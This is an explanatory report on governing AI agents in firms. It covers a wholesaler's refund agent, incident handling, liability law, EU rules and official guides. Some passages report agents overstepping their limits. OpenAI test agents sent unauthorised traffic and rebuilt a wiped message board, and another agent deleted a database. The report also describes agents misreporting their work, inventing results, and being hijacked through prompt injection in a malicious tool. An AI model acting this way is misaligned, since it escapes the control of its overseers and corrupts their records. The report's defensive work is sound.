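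For agents that act quickly, the firm also needs to measure how long people take to interrupt. In a practice system, an agent could start sending a wrong refund every 20 seconds. If a clerk notices after four minutes and needs two more to work out how to stop it, 18 refunds have gone out. The firm should record the two times separately, because a course may help her notice sooner, while a visible stop button would do more to help her stop the agent once she has noticed. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores AI supervisors of other agents on the damage they prevent, minus a penalty for interrupting, and records their false alarms on jobs that would have succeeded. The same scoring would work for human supervisors.

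With these measures, a firm could run the trial that researchers have not yet run. It could train a randomly chosen half of its reviewers this month, compare how many planted errors each group catches, and train the rest next month. Detecting a rise in the share caught from 40% to 60% would take about 100 planted errors per group, such as ten for each of ten reviewers, and somewhat more because one person's results tend to be alike. A small firm would have to collect results over several months or pool them with other firms. A second test three months later would show whether the benefit lasts, and a session without the agent would show whether staff can still do the work themselves.

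## Who answers for what an agent does?

The firm that puts an agent to work usually answers for it to customers and courts. Inside the firm, the agent's owner cannot answer for it alone, because other people set its permissions, check its work and decide how much risk the firm takes. A firm has to assign these jobs before anything goes wrong and give each person enough authority to do theirs.

### Five jobs inside the firm

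Priya Nair is the owner of the wholesaler's refund agent, refunds-01, so she decides what it is for and whether its results are good enough. To do that, she needs access to its log, time to read it, and the power to pause the agent or refuse to give it more work, even if another manager is counting on the savings.

Tom Reilly's technical team sets the permissions, keeps the log and the monitors running, and disables the agent when somebody asks. The team should also be able to disable it without asking Nair, who may be unreachable, and to refuse to connect an agent that has no log.

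Before launch, the risk function challenges the plan by asking what could go wrong and how much damage it would do. It needs the power to delay the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the challenge come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the answer, and that the firm record whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored it.

Internal audit checks months later whether everyone did what they agreed to do. Auditors need access to every log and must be able to report directly to the board. They should not design the controls, because they would then be auditing their own work. IMDA's example of how a firm might divide responsibility covers leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but not auditors. A firm too small for an audit department could ask its accountants or a manager from another department to do the audit.

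The board decides which uses are off limits and how much loss the firm will accept. It also controls the budget for reviewers, and it needs to see error rates and incident reports as well as savings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues from Australian, British and American company law that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves. Ignorance is therefore a poor defence for directors, who ought to know about harm from an agent that staff use without approval.

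According to IMDA, PwC Singapore divides the work similarly for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. A use-case owner answers for appropriate use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, the team that built the system watches for changes to the model, and subject specialists check and approve each draft. This suits a low-stakes job in which nothing happens until a specialist accepts the text. For an agent that sends money, the firm would also have to decide who can stop it. IMDA's account of PwC does not mention this.

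### Six questions about one agent

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a short test in May 2026, in a post that New Business republished. Before a firm connects an agent to real systems or data, it should know who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The wholesaler's answers might look like this, with a sixth question about the risk that remains:

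| Question | Answer for refunds-01 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Priya Nair, head of customer service | Refunds are her department's work |
| Who approves its access? | Helen Marsh, finance director | Nair's figures look better if the limits are loose |
| Who watches it? | The customer-service supervisor by day, the IT duty engineer at night | Alerts need an answer at any hour |
| Who can stop it? | Any customer-service clerk, Nair or the IT duty engineer | Whoever notices first should not have to find a manager |
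| Who investigates? | Daniel Cole, risk manager | Nair or Reilly may have contributed to the fault |
| Who accepts the remaining risk? | The managing director, in writing, once a year | The loss would fall on the whole company |

Each of them also needs a deputy for holidays and illness.

Any clerk can be allowed to stop the agent because a false alarm does little harm. An unnecessary one-hour pause makes about six customers wait, while a real fault could cost up to £3,000 in a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's production lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Restarting the agent should be harder, and the wholesaler could require both Nair and Marsh to agree. Where stopping is dangerous, as with an agent that schedules ambulances, fewer people should be able to stop the agent, and they need a manual system to fall back on.

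The NCSC also wants the people responsible to be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". If Nair's bonus depends on the cost per complaint, she has a reason to leave an agent running even when she has doubts about it.

IMDA points out that some risk always remains after a firm has set its limits, and that the firm must decide whether it can tolerate that risk. The managing director can decide more easily with figures. If the agent makes one wrong refund of £60 each working day, the firm loses about £15,000 a year. A fault that nobody notices for a week could cost £21,000. A leaked customer address cannot be priced this way, so that risk needs a separate decision.

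Even a complete table only shows what the firm plans to do. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns firms against offering an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence is a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. For refunds-01, the trigger might be three wrong refunds in an hour or one email to the wrong person.

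### An incident from detection to restart

A customer in Leeds replies to an email in which the agent refunds-01 sent her the name, address and order of a florist she has never heard of.

1. **Detection.** Megan Evans reads the reply at 10:20 and treats it as an incident, because the trigger for refunds-01 includes an email to the wrong person. Without such a rule, people often notice something odd and carry on. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.
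2. **Stopping the agent.** Evans pauses it at 10:24. Reilly disables its account and holds four emails that are still waiting to go out. The NCSC's August advice also recommends an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard*. That advice is interim, and formal guidance will replace it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports.
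3. **Preserving evidence.** Before anyone repairs anything, Cole suspends automatic deletion and copies the log, the agent's instructions and the emails to a store that the agent cannot reach. He asks the helpdesk supplier and the courier to keep their records too, since they may delete them within days.
4. **Telling those affected.** The log shows that the agent sent seven emails with somebody else's details. Cole tells the seven people whose details it disclosed and asks the recipients to delete the messages. Under UK data-protection law, the wholesaler has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to report it to the Information Commissioner's Office, unless a risk to people is unlikely. Here that means Friday morning. Cole also notifies the insurer, because many policies require prompt notice.
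5. **Finding the cause.** The courier reuses tracking numbers after a year, so some searches return two deliveries. Version 5.1 of the model had always used the newer one. On Monday night the supplier installed version 5.2, which sometimes uses the older one. The wholesaler's harness did not check that the name on the delivery matched the name on the order.
6. **Deciding whether to restart.** Reilly adds the missing check and runs the seven failed cases and 200 old complaints through version 5.2 in a test system. Nair and Marsh then allow a restart, with a clerk approving every email for the first two days.

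Switching back to version 5.1 would have been quicker, but the same fault could then have returned with the next update. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a similar case at OpenAI, where test agents had set up a message board. OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service the agents had used, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

### Where responsibility gets lost

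Everyone involved in the email incident can blame somebody else. The courier's system worked as its manual describes. The helpdesk supplier never promised that two versions of its model would choose the same delivery, and Reilly did not know that tracking numbers could repeat. These explanations may all be true, but the florist still needs somebody to answer her.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre, the part of the Australian Signals Directorate that led the six-agency guidance, describes the same problem with several agents. One agent plans a payment, another retrieves the records and a third makes the payment. Each stays within its limited job, but the payment is wrong. Because the logs are scattered across systems, nobody can establish which component or design choice caused the error. Kurtz and Krawiecka call every handoff between agents a potential accountability gap, because firms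 rarely state explicitly who is responsible for it.

Suppliers add to the parties who may be responsible for what an agent does. IMDA lists model developers, platform providers, toolmakers and application developers, all of whom may contribute to an agent before a firm deploys it. Blycha and colleagues note that current technical protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority was entitled to do so.

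A firm can prevent much of this by making one person accountable for the whole outcome. Nair answers for whether customers get the right refund and email, however many agents and suppliers contribute. Cole may still find four causes and four people who need to change something. A committee can advise Nair, but if its members decide jointly, each can say later that they had doubts.

### The moral crumple zone

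Responsibility can also be assigned to the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

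One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the coverage focused on their errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when the sensors failed.

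The person blamed when an automated system fails is sometimes partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone when she should have been watching the road, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But Uber should have known that people watch badly when almost nothing happens. Federal investigators also criticised its safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

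At the wholesaler, the person at risk is Evans. If she approves a £260 refund to a customer who has already received replacement goods, her name is in the log and the agent's designers are not. Before blaming her, Nair should check four things:

- **Information:** whether the request showed the replacement, or only the agent's summary.
- **Time:** whether Evans had the five minutes that a proper check takes, or 30 seconds.
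- **Authority:** whether she could refuse the refund and stop the agent without asking anyone.
- **Competence:** whether she had practised finding this kind of error.

If one of these was missing, whoever designed her job answers for that part of the mistake. If she had all four and approved the refund without looking, she deserves some of the blame.

Owners should be judged with the same care. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging a decision by what the person who made it knew and how they treated warnings, not by how it turned out. Otherwise people protect their track record by avoiding anything difficult, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. But they also insist that the record of a decision must be able to lead to a correction or a sanction, because otherwise naming someone in it has no effect.

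### Can a firm blame the agent?

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the same website stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused his claim.

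In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the airline's arguments was that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this. It found the airline responsible for everything on its website and said it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one page of the site against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

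The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that only gave information. Still, the reasoning extends easily to agents. A firm that is responsible for what its software tells a customer would have trouble denying responsibility for a refund the software issued or a booking it made.

California has put a similar rule into law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A firm can still argue that its agent did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the claimant was partly at fault, so the law does not make firms liable for every mistake their agents make.

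Suppliers may be directly liable as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company whose software had screened his applications. In July 2024, as Blycha and colleagues note, a federal court in California let him proceed with his claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. The court did not decide at that stage whether Workday had discriminated.

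In a newer case, California sued the agent developer OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court has yet to rule. The ruling could influence what judges expect of other firms, though few run anything as dangerous as OpenAI's hacking tests.

### What the EU will require of deployers

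The EU's AI Act places detailed duties on firms that deploy "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the official text, these deployers must:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use and monitor the system;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
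- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents immediately;
- tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work;
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them.

The second duty comes close to the four conditions for fairly assigning responsibility to Evans, if "support" includes time and information.

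None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

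Systems on the market before those dates fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is unclear how this will work for an agent whose supplier replaces the model every few months. A firm that relies on the exemption could suddenly lose it because the supplier updated the model.

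The wholesaler's refund and invoice agents are almost certainly not high-risk. An agent that sorted applications for a warehouse job would be, and one that used the refund log to rate each clerk's performance could be. The literacy duty described earlier already applies whether or not an agent is high-risk.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The harm can include psychological injury and damage to property of any value, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. A manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update while it still controls the software, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

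A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, but the directive does not cover money that the agent loses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses. If an agent that controls home heating switches off the boiler in January and a family's pipes burst, the family can claim for the damage. But if it signs them up for a tariff that costs €900 too much, they need another legal basis, such as breach of contract or negligence, which the directive leaves to national law. Most losses from office agents are also purely financial.

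The directive also lets courts order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. A supplier with a clear log has a better chance of rebutting such a presumption.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December. Many countries will probably be late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts and five with no public progress. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reports. People generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so in countries that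 miss the deadline they will have to rely on the old national law for now.

### Dividing the loss with a supplier

A customer can sue the wholesaler regardless of the wholesaler's contract with its supplier. The contract determines how much the wholesaler can recover from the supplier afterwards, which is often little because software suppliers commonly limit their liability to a year's fees. If the wholesaler pays £9,600 a year for the helpdesk agent and a fault in it causes a £40,000 loss, under such a limit the supplier pays at most £9,600 and the wholesaler bears at least £30,400. The bank JPMorgan also leaves clients with the losses that their own AI agents cause, according to ActuIA.

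IMDA advises deployers to look for terms on security, performance and data protection, and to ask for logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. Reed Smith recommends clear terms on who supplies security updates, who compensates whom, and who must hand over information for a legal defence. After the email incident, the wholesaler would also want terms that require the supplier to give notice before changing the model and to preserve records when something goes wrong.

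A small customer can rarely change a large supplier's terms, but it can still limit what the agent does. IMDA suggests narrowing an agent's job if the supplier lacks the necessary controls. For example, the drug company MSD by default allows agents built into suppliers' software to work only within that software. The wholesaler could set its spending limits to keep the worst plausible loss to an amount it can afford without the supplier's help.

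### Insurance and certification

Insurance may cover part of the remaining loss, but firms should not assume that an existing policy covers agents. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Cyber policies usually cover break-ins and data breaches, so they may not cover a refund agent that pays too much without any attack. The wholesaler should ask its insurer whether it covers this case and get the answer in writing. Reed Smith also advises companies to check how their product liability, cyber and professional policies fit together.

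An insurer that covers agents will want to know what they can do without approval, how much they can spend, who can stop them and what has gone wrong before. A firm with a register and usable logs can answer these questions in an afternoon.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, links certification to insurance. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Companies must assign responsibility for their agents, vet suppliers, keep logs and have plans for breaches, harmful outputs and false answers. An outside auditor examines the evidence, and testers run test attacks on the agent at least every three months.

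Regular testing makes this certificate more informative than one based on documents alone. But a certificate for the helpdesk supplier's agent doesn't cover the permissions the wholesaler gives the agent or the time Evans has to check its requests. The company behind the standard also profits when firms adopt it. The best evidence that the scheme works would be claims data showing that certified agents cause smaller losses, but nobody seems to have published any.

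### Is existing liability law enough?

Moffatt won without any special law on AI, which is a good argument that ordinary law can cope. Courts have long decided whether companies took reasonable care, and they can apply the same test to a company's use of agents. A firm cannot easily escape liability by arguing that agents are unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents have made unauthorised and irreversible actions foreseeable. A deployer can be liable if it could have foreseen that kind of harm, even if it could not have foreseen the exact mistake.

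The argument for new rules is mostly that it can be hard to prove which firm was at fault. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and there was only one company to sue. A customer who loses £400 because of an error in the exchanges between three firms' agents would need someone to trace it through all their logs. Ten hours of an expert's time at £200 an hour would cost £2,000, five times the loss, so a customer with a good legal claim may have no sensible way to pursue it.

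The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports a renewed attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament is divided. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But product liability already covers an exploding charger, and the new Product Liability Directive extends that protection to software. The stronger case for another law is that a customer can lose money and be unable to find out why.

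Blycha and colleagues go much further, proposing a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks before the agent acts. This could help when agents from different companies deal with one another, but governments and firms would have to build a great deal of new infrastructure. Blycha and colleagues list testing the proposal in practice among their open questions. They also warn against making deployers liable for all harm regardless of fault before firms can manage and insure that risk, since that liability could deter firms from using agents.

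A smaller reform would give people with financial losses the same help with proof that the Product Liability Directive gives people with injuries. If a firm could not produce a readable log of what its agent did, a court could presume that the agent caused the loss. The customer with the £400 claim would no longer need the expert, and a firm that already keeps good logs would have little more to do.

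## What do official guides recommend before scaling, and how many firms do it?

Governments largely agree that before a firm runs more agents, it should keep a register of them, give each one a separate identity and narrow permissions, keep logs, require human approval for risky actions, run tests and make clear who is responsible. They disagree about how much agents should do on their own today. Few firms seem to have taken all the recommended measures, but the figures are unreliable because most come from companies that sell governance software or advice.

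Two guides cover the subject most fully. Singapore's regulator IMDA published its framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it to version 1.5 in May. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies published their guide the same month. Both are voluntary, though a court might consult them to judge whether a firm took reasonable care.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA wrote its framework for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. More than 60 companies commented on the first version, and several supplied case studies about themselves. The framework has four parts.

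The first recommendation is to assess and limit the risks. A firm estimates how likely an agent is to go wrong and how much harm it would do. Mistakes become more likely when an agent chooses its own steps, does complex work, reads material from outsiders or interacts with other agents. The harm depends on what data the agent can read, what it can change and whether staff can undo the change. IMDA separates what an agent can do from how freely it decides. For example, an agent that follows a fixed procedure has little freedom, but it may still be able to delete a database. A firm can reduce either the agent's freedom or what it is able to do. The firm may also find that conventional software would do the job better.

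Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, kept both low. Its agents read customers' tax filings and company reports and draft a memo on where the customer's wealth came from. They cannot start a job themselves or decide whether to accept a customer, and staff check the result.

The second part is to make people accountable. The firm decides which actions need a person's approval, settles terms with suppliers, and divides duties among its leaders, product teams, security staff and users. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch every agent in a large deployment, so it also recommends automatic monitoring and regular checks on whether reviewers are still paying attention.

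The third part covers technical controls and tests. IMDA prefers fixed limits to written instructions, so a firm should remove a dangerous tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. Tests should cover the whole job, including the agent's choice and order of tools. The firm should repeat them because an agent can behave differently on the same input. At the property company City Developments, testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in with seven user accounts and tried to get data that each account should not have access to. For example, a user with access only to property data would ask indirectly about a hotel's revenue.

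IMDA wants firms to review changes made after launch according to their risk. A reworded instruction may need only a quick look, but a new model may need a full review. Version 1.5 also added guidance on risks that arise when agents work together. For example, a customer-support agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent, assigned to protect revenue, blocks the larger refunds.

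The fourth part is enabling users to act responsibly. Customers need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Staff who use agents in their own work also need training. The software company Workday gives users of its recruitment agent a factsheet on what the agent can do, such as compare candidates with a job's requirements, and what it cannot do, such as decide whom to hire.

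The companies' case studies are useful examples but weak evidence that IMDA's advice works. One of the companies, the blockchain firm Stability Solutions, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives the system as much information as possible, which is hard to reconcile with IMDA's advice to give each agent only what its task needs.

### The six-agency guide

The Australian Signals Directorate wrote its guide with two American agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They address governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, and name five kinds of risk:

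- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure set-up, such as checking permissions only when the agent starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, or gives false information about what it has done.
- Structural risks arise when failures spread between connected agents and tools.
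- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a mistake.

The agencies illustrate structural risks with an example in which a planning agent, a search agent and an agent that carries out actions pass vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of capacity. Some steps fail, an agent invents the missing results, and the others accept them. One agent then selects a malicious tool, whose output contains instructions that compromise a second agent and expose confidential data. Fixing one bug would not prevent this sequence of failures. The agencies also warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which gives attackers a reason to describe malicious tools persuasively.

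The guides' recommendations run from design and development to deployment and operation. A firm that buys its agents mostly needs the advice on deployment and operation, and can use the rest to decide what to ask the supplier.

The agencies mainly advise firms to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest that firms consider abolishing a low-value process instead of automating it. Until security practices and standards mature, they want firms to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

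The agencies advise firms to keep agents to low-risk tasks, but some of their other recommendations would then rarely apply. For high-stakes actions, for example, they recommend both agreement among several agents and a person's approval. They also do not define "low-risk" precisely. They probably expect many firms to use agents for riskier tasks anyway, and want those firms to have some protection.

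### What NIST has finished

NIST has not yet finished a set of security controls for firms that use agents. It plans to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of controls, to different kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* shows that the versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals in October 2026. NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents in November and is taking comments until 18 December. Its September guidelines on access tokens are final, but they cover software in general.

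*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the closest NIST has come to finished guidance on agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but note that it may also apply to firms that deploy such agents. It is therefore more relevant to a company whose coding agents work overnight than to the wholesaler with its refund agent.

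NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that breach its limits. A breach caused by prompt injection does not count, because an attacker gave the instruction. They also define near misses, which a smaller firm could usefully record. For example, if the wholesaler's policy check blocks a £2,000 refund that no customer asked for, the firm has lost nothing, but somebody should find out why the agent requested it. Another recommended practice is to design security on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit badly configured systems.

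### The two guides compared

| Measure | Singapore | Six agencies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Issue and track all agent identities centrally | Compare the register with running agents; deny access to any that are missing | Shared; the agencies are stricter |
| Identity | Unique and verifiable; linked to a person, department or supervising agent | Unique, with its own keys; fresh proof before each privileged action | Shared; the agencies are stricter |
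| Least privilege | Only the tools and data the task needs; no more than the user's own rights | The same, with credentials that expire when the job ends | Shared |
| Logging | Decide what to log by purpose; give priority to risky actions | Log comprehensively, including internal reasoning; no agent may alter the log | Different amounts |
| Approval | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | For high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions; the agent never decides when to ask | Shared |
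| Training | A whole part of the framework, including how to keep core skills | A brief recommendation to build AI literacy | Singapore goes much further |
| Testing | Whole jobs, repeatedly, with agents alone and together | The same, with more emphasis on attacks and on evading safeguards | Shared |
| Staged rollout | Widen users, tools and systems gradually | Start with low-risk tasks; reduce autonomy after failures | Shared |
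| Named responsibility | Divide duties among teams and suppliers | Set out legal accountability and ownership of risk in policy | Shared; Singapore gives more detail |
| Autonomy acceptable now | Depends on the risk and the limits | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | The main disagreement |

Neither guide clearly requires one named owner for every agent, and IMDA accepts a department instead. Firms should go further than either guide and name a person, because a department can be on call outside working hours only if someone in it has that job.

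The six agencies are security experts, and their guide covers mostly systems rather than staff training. A firm that followed only this guide could manage its credentials very well and still have an untrained clerk who approves everything.

### How much freedom should agents have now?

The guides would probably lead to different decisions about the wholesaler's refund agent. The agent reads customers' names and addresses and sends money that the firm may not get back. On a strict reading of the Australian Signals Directorate's guide, this task is too sensitive for an agent, but IMDA would probably accept it with the £200 limit, the log and a person's approval for larger refunds.

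IMDA's examples include an agent that runs the monthly payroll at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. These are strong protections, but Terminal 3 sells privacy technology, and its account includes no results from outside testers.

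In a case study on the OpenClaw agent, IMDA advises firms not to use the product as supplied in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. It also advises against creating one "all-powerful" agent.

The guides differ partly because security agencies deal with the consequences of attacks, while IMDA's job includes helping Singapore's digital industry grow. The agencies' rule is a sensible default for a firm that has no limits or logs yet. But if applied permanently, it would rule out much of customer service, including small refunds that do little harm when they go wrong. The size of the worst plausible loss and whether staff can reverse it seem better criteria than whether a task involves money.

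### What has to come first

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors list several prerequisites for introducing agents, including strong authentication, least privilege, expiring credentials, an analysis of likely attacks and a tested incident plan. They also call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites". IMDA recommends that firms set agents' limits and identities during planning, assign responsibility after approving the project, and run tests before launch.

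Neither guide ranks the measures one by one. But some measures depend on others, which suggests this order:

1. Choose a low-risk task and name an owner. Somebody has to be able to decide that the firm should not use an agent for the job, and to settle the questions that follow.
2. Enter the agent in the register and give it its own account. If it shares a login, staff cannot limit, trace or stop it separately.
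3. Limit its access and spending. These limits cap the loss even if every later check fails.
4. Turn on the log and basic alerts, and set up a way to stop the agent and restore its data. The firm needs these before testing, because a failed test teaches little without a record of what happened.
5. Choose the approval checkpoints and train the people who will staff them. The firm should set the limits first, because they determine how many requests are left for people to read.
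6. Test everything together, including forbidden actions and the stop procedure. Earlier tests of single parts are useful, but they cannot show whether an alert reaches a trained person in time.

Some measures can wait until after a small launch. Monitors that detect unusual behaviour, for example, first need a record of normal behaviour. Refresher courses, outside audits and certification can also come later. Firms that do not use long chains of agents can delay setting standards for them.

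A firm that already runs agents cannot follow this order exactly. It should start with the register, because it may not know which agents it has, and then cut the permissions of the most powerful ones before doing anything else.

### Bain's advice

The management consultancy Bain gives advice similar to that in the official guides. It groups controls into five areas: identity, behaviour, the information an agent uses, observation and testing, and accountability. It recommends keeping a central register that includes agents still in development, and giving an agent more autonomy only after it has performed well.

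Bain puts more emphasis on automatic enforcement. It argues that the platform that runs the agents has to enforce the rules, because assessment forms and review meetings cannot keep up with hundreds of agents. It also focuses more on cost and recommends a spending cap for each agent, because an agent can run up a large computing bill by repeating its own steps or calling other agents. Its position on autonomy is closer to IMDA's than to that of the six agencies, because it expects people to supervise agents without approving most actions.

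Bain sells companies advice on technology and strategy, so it benefits if they see governance as a way to use more agents. It says successful organisations start with narrow, reversible tasks, but does not name those organisations or show how it compared them with less successful ones. The advice is still plausible, and it partly runs against Bain's interest, since a consultancy could usually earn more from a larger programme.

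### How many firms have these measures?

In the largest recent survey, the research company Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers about AI, and 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control its use. That figure doesn't show how many firms follow the official recommendations before scaling. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that all the respondents worked for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, in North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Gadgets Magazine's *79 PERCENT OF APAC FIRMS SAY AI SPENDING IS TOO INCREMENTAL* (2026) attributes the survey to Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services.

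The 87% measures dissatisfaction rather than a lack of controls, because managers who already have a good register may still want a better one, and others may be content with no controls at all. Among companies with revenue up to $5 billion, 90% wanted a better approach, compared with only 70% of larger ones. For these figures to average 87%, about 85% of the answers must have come from the smaller companies, so the overall figure is less informative about the largest ones.

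For each of five kinds of AI, 54% to 59% of respondents also said that their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. But the five kinds included predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which is often conventional software that follows fixed steps. So the survey does not show that half of large companies have unsupervised agents like the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

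Other surveys come closer to counting how many firms have controls. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY with Oxford Economics. Its *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* (2026) describes one by HFS Research with the cloud company Rackspace. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) cites BSI's own research, and Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) presents a survey for the software company AvePoint.

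| Company behind the survey | What it sells | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| EY | Audit and consulting | 6% of 1,754 senior leaders had monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents; 41% let agents make or approve material decisions |
| BSI | Standards and certification | 38% of organisations had an AI governance programme |
| AvePoint | Software for governing data and AI | 21.1% of 750 organisations could not account for unapproved agents |
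| Rackspace | Cloud and AI services | 96% reported significant governance gaps |

The 6% and 38% figures are compatible because they measure different things. A governance programme can be little more than a policy and a committee, while EY's measure requires three capabilities that cover most or all agents. If 40% of firms had each capability, independently of the others, only 6.4% would have all three. In practice, firms with one capability are probably more likely to have the others, but strict definitions still produce low figures.

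None of these surveys shows how many firms have all the measures in the two guides. The best guess is that a minority do, perhaps a small one. The earlier finding that only about a fifth of organisations gave agents separate identities supports this guess.

### Why sellers keep finding gaps

A company that sells a remedy has a reason to survey firms about the problem. It also chooses the questions, and almost anyone responsible for controls will say they need to improve if asked. The company might not publish a survey that found most firms well prepared. EY (2026), which sells help with AI governance, announced an "AI governance gap" in September, before its survey with Oxford Economics. Osterman Research uses the 21.1% figure to argue that firms need a "trust layer", which AvePoint's products are meant to supply.

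The gaps could also be larger than the surveys show, since managers cannot report agents they do not know about. Changes over time are somewhat more informative than a single year's figures, because a survey's sponsor has the same interest in the results each year. According to Osterman Research, the share of organisations that did not know whether staff used unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Some of that rise may be due to differences in who responded, but it is also consistent with the spread of agents in everyday software.

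### Does governance first make scaling succeed?

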